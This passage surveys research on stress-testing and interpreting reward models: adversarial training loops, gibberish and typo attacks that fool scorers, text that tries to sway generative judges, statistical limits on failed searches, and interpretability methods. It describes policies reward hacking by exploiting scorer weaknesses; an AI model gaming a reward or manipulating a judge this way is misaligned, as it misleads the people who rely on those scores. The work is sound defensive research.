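*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* pairs each attack answer with an ordinary answer that scored above average, then adds about 1,000 such pairs to the training data. It trains a new reward model from scratch, attacks that one, and repeats. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired reward model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with conventional RLHF. In an experiment with a gold reward, though, peak quality improved only a little, so the main benefit was that training went wrong later. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the attack answers were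 too much alike.

The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Training one attack policy takes about as much compute as training the assistant, so this kind of search is unlikely to be a low-compute preliminary check.

For REFORM, Pathmanathan and Huang picked the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranked most confidently, generated variants of both answers, and added the variants that reversed the ranking to the training data. The retrained reward models were on average more robust to padding, repetition and misspelling, but slightly less robust to odd capitalization. On 512 ordinary test pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. These drops amount to 3 and 9 pairs and could be due to chance. Policies optimized with the new reward models through best-of-16 sampling, reinforcement learning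 or DPO were about as harmless as before or slightly more so.

Fine-tuning the existing reward model on the new pairs alone lowered its accuracy from 68.8% to 51.5%, little better than guessing. Retraining on the old and new pairs together is slower but much safer.

A reward model that has learned to ignore misspellings won't penalize the policy for making them. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that this does little harm because the starting policy spells well and the KL penalty keeps the trained policy close to it. The team should still decide which changes it wants the reward model to ignore before generating thousands of examples that train the model to ignore them.

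Training against one kind of attack may not protect against another. Tamber and colleagues measured how often each attack succeeded against an untrained reward model, one trained only against gradient-guided swaps, and one trained with a combination of methods:

| Attack | No adversarial training | Trained against gradient-guided swaps | Combined training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and similar slips | 93% | 74% | 63% |
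| Gradient-guided swaps | 95% | 68% | 65% |
| Plausible word replacements | 99% | 97% | 97% |

The success rates understate the repair. With combined training, slips needed an average of 276 edits instead of 98, and word replacements needed 83 instead of 49. A policy in training does not run a 512-step search on each answer, so making failures harder to reach can help even if such a search still finds them.

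The repaired reward model produced modestly better policies. With a KL penalty of β = 0.01, a Gemini judge preferred answers from the policy trained with the repaired reward model 46.3% of the time, preferred answers from the policy trained with the ordinary one 42.6% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. With β = 0.02, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. A more strongly trained reward model fitted the held-out preference pairs worse than the ordinary one but still produced better policies, so a small loss on an average-case test may be worth accepting.

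Language models or reward models, not people, evaluated the final policies in all three studies. These models can miss the failures that the searches find, so the evidence that adversarial training delays reward hacking is encouraging but weaker than the attack results that people checked.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other without outside grounding can come to rely on the same shortcuts. A team that automates repeated rounds of attack and repair should therefore keep adding fresh human labels.

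*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of a search to train a detector. While one policy looks for answers that exploit weaknesses in a frozen reward model, a second model learns to recognize those answers from the reward model's internal representations. During RLHF, this detector lowers the reward for answers that look like exploits. Detectors trained on one type of exploit also helped suppress others, so they may help with failures the search did not cover.

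### Which answers count as failures

A tester must decide whether to search all possible text or only answers that the policy might learn to write. The wider search finds more failures, but the policy may never produce many of them.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained an attack policy using only the reward model's scores. The policy's output turned into meaningless text before it reached the reward model. They targeted the Llama-based Skywork model in which the automated bias search had found a preference for triple spaces. GPT-5's answers scored 17.5 on average, while the more successful of two kinds of gibberish averaged 43.8. All 800 samples of that kind outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

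A policy in ordinary training would have trouble learning to write this gibberish. Suppose its starting version gives each token of the gibberish a probability of 1 in 1,000. With β = 0.05, a policy that wrote such text reliably would incur a KL penalty of 0.05 × log 1,000, or about 0.35 points, per token, which would cancel the whole 26-point lead after 76 tokens. The search had no KL penalty and allowed answers of up to 2,048 tokens. A team that trains without a KL penalty lacks this protection, though its policy would still have to come across high-scoring gibberish before learning to produce it.

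Liang and colleagues record two kinds of failure separately in their test. In the first, the reward model overrates a harmful answer that the policy would not write itself. In the second, the policy does write a harmful answer and the reward model approves it. The second kind is more urgent because nothing in training would discourage the behaviour. Examples of the first kind still go into the reward model's new training data, because the policy may change.

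ReQueST offers a way to search between the two extremes. It maximizes

usefulness of the trajectory + λ · log(probability of the trajectory)

where the probability comes from the model of the simulated world. With λ at zero, the search can produce trajectories that a user can't interpret and an agent would never follow. A very high λ restricts the search to ordinary behaviour. In a car-racing game, where training and test conditions were alike, the most realistic trajectories worked best. In the navigation task, where the danger lay outside the agent's training experience, the unrealistic ones did.

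When deciding whether to start training, it makes sense to concentrate on answers the policy could plausibly reach. The fictional team can compute how probable each failure is under its starting assistant and deal with the most likely ones first. A fluent answer that invents a visa fee should be dealt with well before a page of gibberish.

But a strange failure can matter even if the assistant is unlikely to write it. Adv-RM found answers without punctuation and answers with nonsense in the middle, which few assistants would produce, yet adding them to the training data delayed reward hacking by ordinary policies. Odd and ordinary failures may share some causes. And if the team also uses its reward model to screen text written by outsiders, that text can contain failures the assistant would never write.

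### Attacks on generative judges

Generative judges can be fooled in these ways too. Earlier studies reviewed by Zhang, Huo and colleagues found that judges can give high marks to answers with almost no content, and that an answer can get a higher mark by claiming general agreement or imitating the form of careful reasoning. Badly formed text can also disrupt the template that presents the answer to the judge. Because a judge may respond to text addressed to it, a test should include answers that try to influence the verdict as well as answers that are simply wrong.

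Searching for failures is also slower with a judge. The search by Tamber and colleagues can score up to 131,000 versions of one answer, which is manageable with a scalar reward model but takes much more compute if each score requires a written assessment. A judge may also give the same answer different scores on different runs, so a search that keeps the highest scores will keep some that were high by chance. The team should have the judge score each apparent failure several more times before treating it as a weakness.

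### When the search finds nothing

Suppose the team samples 500 answers to general-knowledge questions and finds none that is both bad and highly scored. If the true rate of such answers were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^500. This chance falls to 5% at p = 0.6%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.6%. A convenient approximation for n samples without a failure is

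upper limit = 3 / n

A limit of 0.6% is not very reassuring once the team selects outputs by score. If 0.6% of answers were bad and always scored highest, best-of-64 sampling would return a bad answer about 32% of the time. To show that best-of-64 sampling returns a bad answer less than 1% of the time, the team would need about 19,000 random answers without a failure.

The team can avoid most of the reading by generating 1,000 answers to each of 50 prompts and having someone read only the answer to each prompt that the reward model scores highest. If 1 in 1,000 answers were bad and always scored highest, about 32 of the 50 answers read would be bad. If none of the 50 is bad, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 50,000, or 0.006%. This limit applies only to failures that outscore every good answer. The method takes a tenth of the labels that the random sample took and gives a limit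 a hundred times lower, but it requires generating and scoring 50,000 answers.

Both limits apply only to the distribution that produced the answers. Zhang, Huo and colleagues also scored 800 strings of random tokens, and none scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. By the formula, fewer than about 0.4% of random strings would score higher. That is probably true, but the test didn't reveal that an optimizer could find gibberish that wins every time. Likewise, 50,000 answers from today's assistant can't show how the reward model will score the answers the assistant learns to write.

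A failed search with an optimizer is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on the method and on how long the search ran. Tamber and colleagues found that smaller search budgets could make reward models look misleadingly robust. The evidence is weaker still when a repeated search fails on a reward model that has already trained on that search's results. Liang and colleagues ran the same search before and after repair, and the share of successful attacks fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. A different search is needed because the reward model trained against gradient-guided swaps resisted those swaps much better, but plausible word replacements still fooled it 97% of the time.

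The fictional team already knows that its reward model gives confident visa answers an extra 0.8 points, so it can test whether its search is strong enough by checking whether the search finds this weakness. If the search doesn't find confident answers that leave out a necessary warning, the team should assume that the search would miss other failures of similar size, and either run it for longer or replace the part that judges quality.

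## Looking inside the reward model

Most of the tests so far feed text to the reward model and measure only its score. They can show that confident visa answers score 0.8 points higher, but not how the network computes the difference. They also miss any fault that no test input triggers. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's output by examining how the network computes it. If this worked well, the fictional team could find a fault without first thinking of an answer that exposes it.

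### Saliency maps and hand-made inputs

Michaud and colleagues worked in small simulated worlds where they knew the true reward. They trained each reward model to predict that reward on an expert agent's moves. This is easier than learning from human preferences, because the labels contain no mistakes.

In the simplest world, an agent moves around an 11-by-11 grid towards a goal in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent reaches and covers the goal square, and 0 otherwise. For each move, the reward model receives a greyscale image of the grid before the move and another after it.

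To find out which pixels mattered, the researchers computed a saliency map, which records how strongly the reward model's output r responds to a small change in each pixel:

saliency of pixel i = | ∂r / ∂(pixel i) |

The true rule uses both images, since the first shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent is on it. But the reward model responded almost entirely to the second image. The researchers guessed that it had learned a different rule, which outputs 1 if no goal is visible after the move and 0 otherwise. In training, the goal disappears only when the agent covers it, so the two rules always give the same output.

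They tested this guess with hand-made images. When they erased the goal, the output was close to 1, although the agent had achieved nothing. When they added a second goal and put the agent on one of the two, the output was close to 0 instead of 1. With many goals on the grid, the output was a large negative number. The reward model had learned to penalize visible goals instead of rewarding the agent for reaching one.

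Policies trained on this faulty reward did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true one. This held even in a new world with two goals, where the reward model gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 for every other move. Reaching a goal still gave the highest reward, so the policy learned to do it. Michaud and colleagues point out that the same reward would fail badly in a world with an object that removes all the goals when touched, because the agent would learn to touch it.

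They also examined reward models for two Atari games with occlusion maps, which blur one region of the screen at a time and record how much the model's output changes. In Breakout, where the player knocks out blocks with a ball, the output depended mostly on the ball. In Seaquest, it depended mostly on the on-screen score. Seaquest updates the score as soon as the player earns points, so the reward model only had to detect a change in the digits. Breakout updates its score one step later, so this shortcut doesn't work there.

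Hiding the counter left the Breakout reward model's output unchanged and made the Seaquest model's output much noisier. The researchers then trained policies with the counter shown and hidden, and measured the true reward that each one earned:

| Game | Counter | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | Hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
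| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | Hidden | 934 | 540 |

In Seaquest, the policy trained on the learned reward did 41% as well as the one trained on the true reward when the counter was shown, and 58% as well when it was hidden. Losing its main source of information apparently did not make the reward model worse for training, though four numbers per game are too few to be sure.

The methods found a real fault in the grid world and another in Seaquest, but neither predicted how well the policy would do. Michaud and colleagues call the methods conservative, meaning they flag major problems along with many differences that don't matter. Several more elaborate saliency methods performed poorly in their setting.

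### Simplifying a reward before displaying it

Some of those irrelevant differences arise because reward functions that look very different can lead to the same behaviour. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) look for the simplest reward function equivalent to the learned one and display that instead.

They use a kind of equivalence called potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state of the world and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

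new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state. The agent can't change where it starts, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

For example, suppose a corridor has squares A and B, followed by a goal. The original reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. Let γ be 0.9 and let the potentials of A, B and the goal be −2, −1 and 0. Moving from A to B now earns 1.1, going back from B to A earns −0.8, and reaching the goal from B earns 2. Standing still in A earns 0.2 per step, even though it makes no progress. The best policy is still to walk to the goal, because that gives a discounted total of 2.9 from A, compared with 2.0 for standing still forever.

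Jenner and Gleave reverse this process by searching for the potential that makes the rewards as sparse as possible (mostly zero) or as smooth as possible over time. The search only has to query the reward function, so it works with any kind of reward model. In a 10-by-10 grid world, the researchers deliberately obscured a simple reward with shaping, and the search recovered something close to the original.

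The method worked less well on learned rewards. A grid-world reward learned from preference comparisons still looked very noisy after simplification, although the goal was somewhat easier to see. In a task where a car must climb a hill, the simplified rewards were clearer but also noisy. Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in the learned reward, because the method removed shaping cleanly from the true reward. If so, the method is useful even when the result is hard to read, because it removes harmless complexity and leaves the errors.

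If a language reward model scores only complete answers, the team can simply subtract each prompt's average score before comparing scores across prompts, because only the differences between answers to the same prompt matter.

### Comparing alternative courses of action

A reward is also easier to understand when compared with the reward for an alternative behavior. If a reward model gives a car 4 points for driving straight and 2 for swerving on the same stretch of road, a person can guess that it penalizes swerving. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, generate such comparisons automatically. Each comparison shows part of an agent's trajectory, an alternative that starts from the same state, and the average reward for each.

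They search for alternatives that change the reward a lot but stay similar to the original. The search also favours plausible, short alternatives that begin at an important decision and differ from those already shown. They tried it in a simulated burning building where an agent rescues seven people and fights the fire.

To measure how informative the comparisons were, the researchers trained a neural network on 800 of them as a stand-in for a human reader. The network predicted the rewards of trajectories it had not seen. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual rewards, so it learned something about the reward function but missed a great deal. They studied one reward function in one environment and did not test the explanations on people.

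The method also starts from trajectories of a policy already trained on the reward. A team still deciding whether to train would have to use a different policy, whose behaviour might not reveal the same faults.

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) applies a similar idea to text. It rewrites answers to change general qualities and separates the rewrites that reverse the reward model's preference from those that don't. The method is close to a matched-pair test, and it may not find a rewrite that reverses a given preference.

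### Tracing a score through the layers

Inside a language reward model, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers. The final step of a scalar model turns the finished list, h, into a score by taking a weighted sum:

r = w · h + b

Since h is a sum of what the layers added, the score splits exactly into one contribution from each part of the network, a calculation called attribution. Nadaf (2026) used *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, to apply attribution to ArmoRM and to an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model older than the one in the bias search. Each model has 32 layers with two parts per layer. The last part of the last layer was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 preference pairs.

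A high attribution for the last layer doesn't establish that the preference is computed there. Nadaf tested this with activation patching, which replaces one part's output on the better answer with its output on the worse answer, reruns the rest of the network, and measures how the score changes. On a helpfulness pair, attribution gave the last layer's part 5.6 points, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the corresponding part of the first layer changed the score by 30.3 points.

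Across the 64 parts, the average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Each average comes from only three pairs, but the disagreement is large enough that attribution shouldn't be used to decide which part causes a bias.

Patching can also be misleading, because a large effect doesn't mean that the preference is located in the patched layer. Every later layer depends on the first, so disturbing the first layer changes almost everything after it.

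Nadaf also looked for directions in h that stand for concepts such as confidence and agreement, then pushed the Skywork model's internal state along each direction. Pushing towards confidence raised the score by about 0.77 points per unit, but pushing towards hedging, which is nearly the opposite of confidence, raised it by 0.71. Pushing towards agreement raised it by 1.0, yet the model strongly penalized actual sycophantic answers in a test on only two pairs. The directions probably pick up something that these concepts share. The fictional team couldn't use them to tell whether its reward model prefers confident answers or cautious ones.

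### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in h usually has no clear meaning because it takes part in representing many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite h as a combination of features, only a few of which are active for any given text:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + c

Each d is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, each f measures how active that feature is, and c is a constant. There are many more features than numbers in h. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of h, and limiting how many features are active at once encourages each one to stand for a single recognizable thing. A person or a language model then labels each feature after reading the texts that activate it.

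Because the score is a weighted sum of h, it also splits into contributions from the features. Feature i contributes

f_i × (w · d_i)

to the score, apart from the reconstruction error. The second factor is the same for every answer, so a tester can compute it once and list the features that raise or lower scores. *IR³* (2026) calls such a list a scorecard and makes one for a reward function that it has reconstructed. If a feature for "states a fee without qualification" had a weight of 0.2 and an activity of 3, it would add 0.6 points.

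In 2024, researchers tried this on a 7-billion-parameter preference model (another term for a reward model). Adding thanks and "No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, and turning off four features that responded to these phrases removed much of the gain. The model also gave very high scores to answers that told users they were right, but turning off the relevant features showed that they explained only part of those high scores.

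Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the features into the reward model itself. Their model, SARM, keeps the first half of a language model's layers, passes their output through a sparse autoencoder, and computes the score directly from the features. The version built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 4 billion parameters after the cut and 65,536 features, with at most 192 active at a time. It scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for an ordinary Skywork model nearly twice its size, so making a reward model easier to interpret doesn't have to make it less accurate.

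There is more reason to doubt the labels than the arithmetic. SARM has a feature labelled "Ethical considerations" that raises the score. One of its three example texts warns against asking for sensitive information by email, but another is a stock closing line inviting further questions. If the feature partly rewards polite endings, its label is misleading, and the feature has the same kind of bias as the preference for "Hope this helps!".

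*SparseRM* (2025) trained a preference model on features from a Gemma language model and examined the top ten features for judging truthfulness. Four were directly about whether a statement is correct, including one for "WRONG, untrue remarks". The other six are less directly related to truth, and any of them might be a shortcut.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, tested whether the features had uses beyond description. They trained reward models on about 102,000 safety preference pairs and found 32 features that were clearly related to safety and much more active in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, or the reverse. They then used these features to pick the pairs from which a model would learn the most about safety, and reversed the labels on those pairs.

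Using the features to choose 0.5% of the pairs, or about 500, and reversing their labels lowered one model's safety accuracy from 92.3% to 83.1% but barely changed its accuracy on ordinary chat. Choosing pairs by the size of the score difference instead lowered safety accuracy only to 89.9%. When 5% of the labels were reversed, choosing by score difference also severely damaged chat accuracy, while choosing by features left it intact. The features therefore captured something specific to safety.

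Using the features to improve a reward model had a smaller effect. Removing the 4% of pairs that scored worst on the features raised safety accuracy by 1.9 points in the smaller model and 1.6 in the larger one. Removing pairs by score difference instead raised it by 0.5 points in the smaller model and lowered it by 0.4 in the larger one.

Features that separate high scores from low ones can still be trivial. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a policy's internal activations during high-reward and low-reward reasoning. Its features separated the two groups well, but mostly reflected the form of a completed solution rather than good reasoning. Features from a sparse autoencoder trained without reward information did not separate the groups at all.

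### Comparison with reading high-scoring answers

A much simpler method is to read the answers that the reward model scores highest, guess what they have in common, and test the guess with matched pairs. Someone raised this alternative as an objection to the 2024 preference-model work, which found features for thanks and agreement, patterns an attentive reader might well have noticed. The reply was that sparse autoencoders can suggest hypotheses and help isolate their effects. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that they find more than a reader would.

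Neither the SARM nor the SAFER experiments settle the question. SAFER did better than selecting pairs by score difference, but Shi and colleagues did not test whether a person given the same pairs could find the problem.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders more broadly and gives reason for doubt. It used 113 datasets to train probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations. For instance, one probe was trained to predict whether a headline had run on the front page. The paper compared probes that used sparse-autoencoder features with ordinary methods such as logistic regression on the raw activations.

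With plenty of data, the feature-based probe looked best for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding such probes to the available options slightly lowered average performance on new examples. They also did not help overall when data was scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labeled. Features looked promising for finding spurious correlations, but simpler methods did about as well. The tests used ordinary language models rather than reward models, and compared features with other automatic methods rather than with people reading answers. Kantamneni and colleagues count the preference-model work among the few promising practical results, but note that each of these results covers a single example.

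The automatic bias search found the preference for invented quotations without using the reward model's internals. The evidence so far suggests that a team with limited time should start with that search.

Nadaf reports that training a sparse autoencoder on one layer of an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes 8 to 24 hours on a single A100 graphics processor. Patching every part of the model for one preference pair takes about half an hour, so the team would need about 16 hours for its 32 misranked visa pairs. Attribution takes only about 10 seconds per pair, but it can't show what caused the mistake.

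Sparse features may be more useful for checking matched pairs than for replacing them. When a language model rewrites a visa answer to sound confident, the team can compare the features active in the two versions. If a feature for lists or closing pleasantries also changed, the rewrite altered more than confidence. This check depends on good labels. The team can't label a feature that none of its texts activate, so it still needs to find the right inputs.

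### Scores for named qualities

Developers can instead design a reward model to report separate scores that people can read. ArmoRM, released in 2024, predicts 19 of them, and a gate decides how much each one counts for a particular prompt:

score = g₁(prompt) · s₁(answer) + … + g₁₉(prompt) · s₁₉(answer)

The gate might give correctness a large weight for a question about visa fees, but not for a request for a poem. If an answer with an invented fee gets a high total score, the team can see whether the correctness score was wrong or the gate gave correctness too little weight.

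ArmoRM is no longer a strong reward model. In the RewardBench 2 results that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, it scores 66.5%, while QRM, a later model in the same tradition, scores 70.7%. SARM is also an attempt to improve on this design. Zhang and colleagues object that multi-score models need people to rate every quality separately, which is expensive, and that nobody can see how the network arrives at each score.

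ArmoRM's strong preference for bold text shows why the second objection matters. A score named "helpfulness" can be biased towards bold text, and its name makes the result look better explained than it is.

The separate qualities may also overlap inside the network. Nadaf extracted directions for four qualities from ArmoRM, and the similarity between pairs of directions ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, where 1 means identical, so two of the four were almost the same. A team using such a model should run its matched pairs on each score separately, and check that adding a false fee lowers the correctness score more than, say, the coherence score.

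Rubrics offer a similar breakdown, with criteria that a person can read. The same check works for them. A tester changes an answer so that it fails one item, then sees whether the judge lowers that mark and leaves the others unchanged.

### Judges' written reasons

Generative judges explain their verdicts in ordinary language, but a judge can write a convincing reason that had little to do with its verdict. An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual basis of the decision.

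Writing out reasons does affect the verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges generally became less consistent when told to give a verdict without an explanation. Explaining therefore helps, but the stated reasons may not be the ones that decided the verdict.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether judges object to a known fault for the right reason. The fault is citing a technical document that a newer one has replaced. When judges had the text of both documents, their verdicts and reasons mostly matched. GPT-5.5 objected to 46 of 48 faulty answers and gave the right reason for all 46. In a pilot where the judge saw only the citation, Gemini objected to all 24 faulty answers but gave the right reason for only 11. A test that counted only verdicts would have given Gemini a perfect score for catching faults.

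Judges also objected to good answers for unrelated reasons. With both texts, Claude objected to 19 of 48 answers that cited the current document, and Gemini to 22, but neither said that the document was out of date. A team that checks only whether a judge objected will not be able to tell these objections from objections to an outdated document.

Asking another language model to check the reasons may not help much. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judges rated explanations of why a request had been denied. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, but their ratings identified the faithful explanations only slightly better than chance.

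A more specific question worked far better for at least one judge. When asked whether changing exactly the facts named in an explanation would get the request allowed, the judge ranked a valid explanation above an invalid one about 96% of the time, compared with only 56% to 62% for the correctness ratings.

The team can test a reward model's explanation by changing the answer and getting a new verdict. If the judge's stated reason for a loss is that the answer lacked a warning about nationality, the team can add one and run the judge again several times. If the answer still loses every time, the reason was at best incomplete. Most of RewardExplainer's explanations of scalar reward models failed a similar check, and there is no good reason to assume a judge's explanations of its own verdicts would do much better.

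### Whether reward models are easier to interpret than policies

Nadaf argues that reward models are structurally easier to interpret than policies in several ways. A reward model outputs one number, while a policy chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Preference pairs provide ready-made comparisons, and the weights w give researchers a fixed direction to measure against. These advantages make it easier to ask a question about the network, but not necessarily to answer it.

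Nadaf suspects that attribution and patching disagree more in reward models than in ordinary language models, but he did not run the same tests on a policy. The reason may be that a single output leaves more room for different parts of the network to compensate for one another. If so, having only one output could make a reward model's computation harder to trace.

The grid world is the best case for Michaud and colleagues' argument that objectives can be simpler than behaviour. They described what the reward model had learned in one sentence and confirmed this with hand-made inputs. But the reward model's input was a 121-pixel image with one goal in it, and even a correct explanation did not predict how the policy would perform. They concluded that interpreting rewards may require significantly different methods from interpreting policies.

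Developers often build a language reward model from the same language model as the policy, so its internals may be no simpler than the policy's. The sparse autoencoder results are consistent with this, since the autoencoders produce thousands of features with uncertain labels rather than a short description of what the reward model scores highly.

A fair comparison would require planting the same fault in a reward model and in a policy built from the same language model, then giving researchers equal time to find it in each. Without one, the claim is plausible for small reward functions but unproven for the models developers use to train assistants. The better-supported advantage of a reward model is that it is easy to query.

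## Whether test results predict the trained policy

The fictional team's tests so far measure only the reward model. A short calculation shows that a reward model can do very well on such tests and still produce a useless policy. Experiments suggest that some measurements predict how well the policy will perform much better than others.

### Small errors and large regret

A policy's regret is the true reward lost by using it instead of the best available policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a policy trained on a reward model with a small expected error can still have large regret.

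Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible answers, and the starting policy is equally likely to give any of them. Half are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are worthless, with a true reward of 0. The reward model scores them all correctly except for one worthless answer, which it scores 1.1. Its mean squared error is

1.1² / 1,000 ≈ 0.001

and it correctly ranks 99.8% of the pairs made up of a good answer and a worthless one. But a policy that maximizes the score will give the overrated answer every time. It earns nothing, so its regret is 1, the largest possible.

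A low enough error rules this out, provided that every answer has some chance of appearing in the test data. To score a worthless answer above a good one, the reward model must make errors on the two that add up to at least 1. If 1,000 answers are equally likely, its mean squared error must then be at least 0.0005, so any smaller error is safe. With a million answers, the error would have to be below 0.0000005, and an assistant can write far more than a million answers. Fluri and colleagues prove that for any fixed error, however small, large regret remains possible under some realistic data distributions. This can happen when a bad policy mostly gives answers that are rare in the data.

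A KL penalty helps because rare answers are expensive to reach. Putting all the probability on the overrated answer costs ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, while spreading it over the 500 good answers costs only ln 2, or 0.7 nats. With a penalty of weight β, the policy with the highest penalized score gives each answer with a probability proportional to

p_start(answer) · e^(score/β)

At β = 0.05, this policy gives the overrated answer only 1.5% of the time and a good answer almost always otherwise, but at β = 0.01 it gives the overrated answer 98% of the time. The penalty works only while the overrated answer's lead over the good ones is well below β · ln 500. Here the lead is 0.1 points, and β · ln 500 is 0.31 at β = 0.05. If the reward model had scored the overrated answer 1.5, the policy would have given it 98% of the time even at β = 0.05. Fluri and colleagues show that penalties of this kind don't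 remove the problem in general.

Aouad and colleagues cite a related 2023 result showing that a policy trained on an ordinary fitted reward can fail where one trained on a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the reward succeeds, as long as the preference data covers the relevant answers.

### Large differences that do not matter

A reward model can also do worse on a test without producing a worse policy. If the team added 5 points to the score of every visa answer, good or bad, the mean squared error on visa prompts would rise by about 25. Training would still produce the same policy, because the differences in score between answers to the same prompt would not change.

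This is a special case of potential shaping, which Jenner and Gleave reversed to make rewards easier to read. An assistant that answers a prompt once makes a single move, from the prompt to a finished answer. If every finished answer has zero potential, shaping just subtracts the prompt's potential from the score of each answer.

A sensible measure of distance between two rewards should ignore such changes. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed one, called EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. EPIC first puts both rewards into a standard form that removes any shaping, then computes the correlation ρ between them over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is

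√( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

which is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and positive scale, and 1 for exact opposites. For single answers to one prompt, the standard form is simply the score minus the prompt's average score.

Rare errors are also a problem for EPIC. In the example with 1,000 answers, ρ is 0.998 and the distance is 0.035, although the policy earns nothing. *STARC* (Skalse, Farnik and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of distances that bound the worst possible regret from above and below, with constants that depend on the environment. A STARC distance that squares and adds up the errors would still be small in the example, so the constant in its upper bound would have to be large.

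Both methods also need a second reward to compare the learned one with. In a game or simulated world where researchers know the true reward, they can use that. The fictional team has no formula for a good visa answer, so it could only measure the distance between two learned rewards. This could show whether the two reward models differ in substance, but not which one is right.

### Accuracy and human votes

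Theory establishes what can go wrong but not how often it does. To find out how often, someone has to train policies with several reward models and see which policies people prefer. Frick, Li and colleagues did this with nine reward models in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*.

The researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. Each reward model scored all the answers. For each prompt, the researchers made a preference pair in which the chosen answer was the one the reward model scored highest and the rejected answer came from a random place in its ranking. They then trained nine copies of the language model by direct preference optimization. The copies differed only in which reward model had labelled the pairs. In September 2024, users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained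 models.

The table lists the votes alongside each reward model's accuracy at predicting human preferences on hard prompts. Before this training, the language model scored 1178, with an interval of 1168 to 1187.

| Reward model | Accuracy on hard prompts | Policy's score from votes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
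| Skywork 8B | 62.4% | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 1172 | 1163–1180 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| Skywork 27B | 56.6% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |

The choice of reward model clearly mattered. Four of the nine policies did no better than the model they started from, although all nine reward models were popular and ranked well on RewardBench. The best and worst policies were 44 points apart, which means that people would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Size was a poor predictor, since the largest reward model produced the lowest-scoring policy.

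Accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes better than the other measures the researchers tried, with a correlation of 0.77. With only nine reward models, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also picked this measure as the best of many, which tends to inflate its correlation. The table has clear exceptions, such as OffsetBias, which was among the least accurate on hard prompts but trained a good policy.

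How well a reward model's agreement with people predicts the trained policy depends heavily on how that agreement is measured. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model put 20 language models in almost the same order as human voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.95 on hard prompts. But it often picked the wrong answer within a pair, and the policy trained with it finished near the bottom of those compared. Training uses scores for individual answers, so a reward model whose average scores rank language models correctly can still produce a poor policy.

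*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, the paper behind the benchmark, also reports that a reward model's weaker categories predicted the votes better than its average did. The correlation between accuracy and the votes reached 0.80 when the researchers used a score near the bottom of each model's range across categories. They explain that a policy can exploit any category in which the reward model is weak. If they are right, the fictional team should give more weight to its 47% on official procedures than to its 85% overall.

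The accuracy of the reward model may matter differently in reinforcement learning, where a policy can find new ways to raise the score during training. The experiment did not allow this, because it used direct preference optimization to train each policy on answers that the starting model had already written.

### The spread of the scores

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model's accuracy does not measure everything that matters for training a policy with reinforcement learning. They cite three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not reliably train better policies, and offer an explanation.

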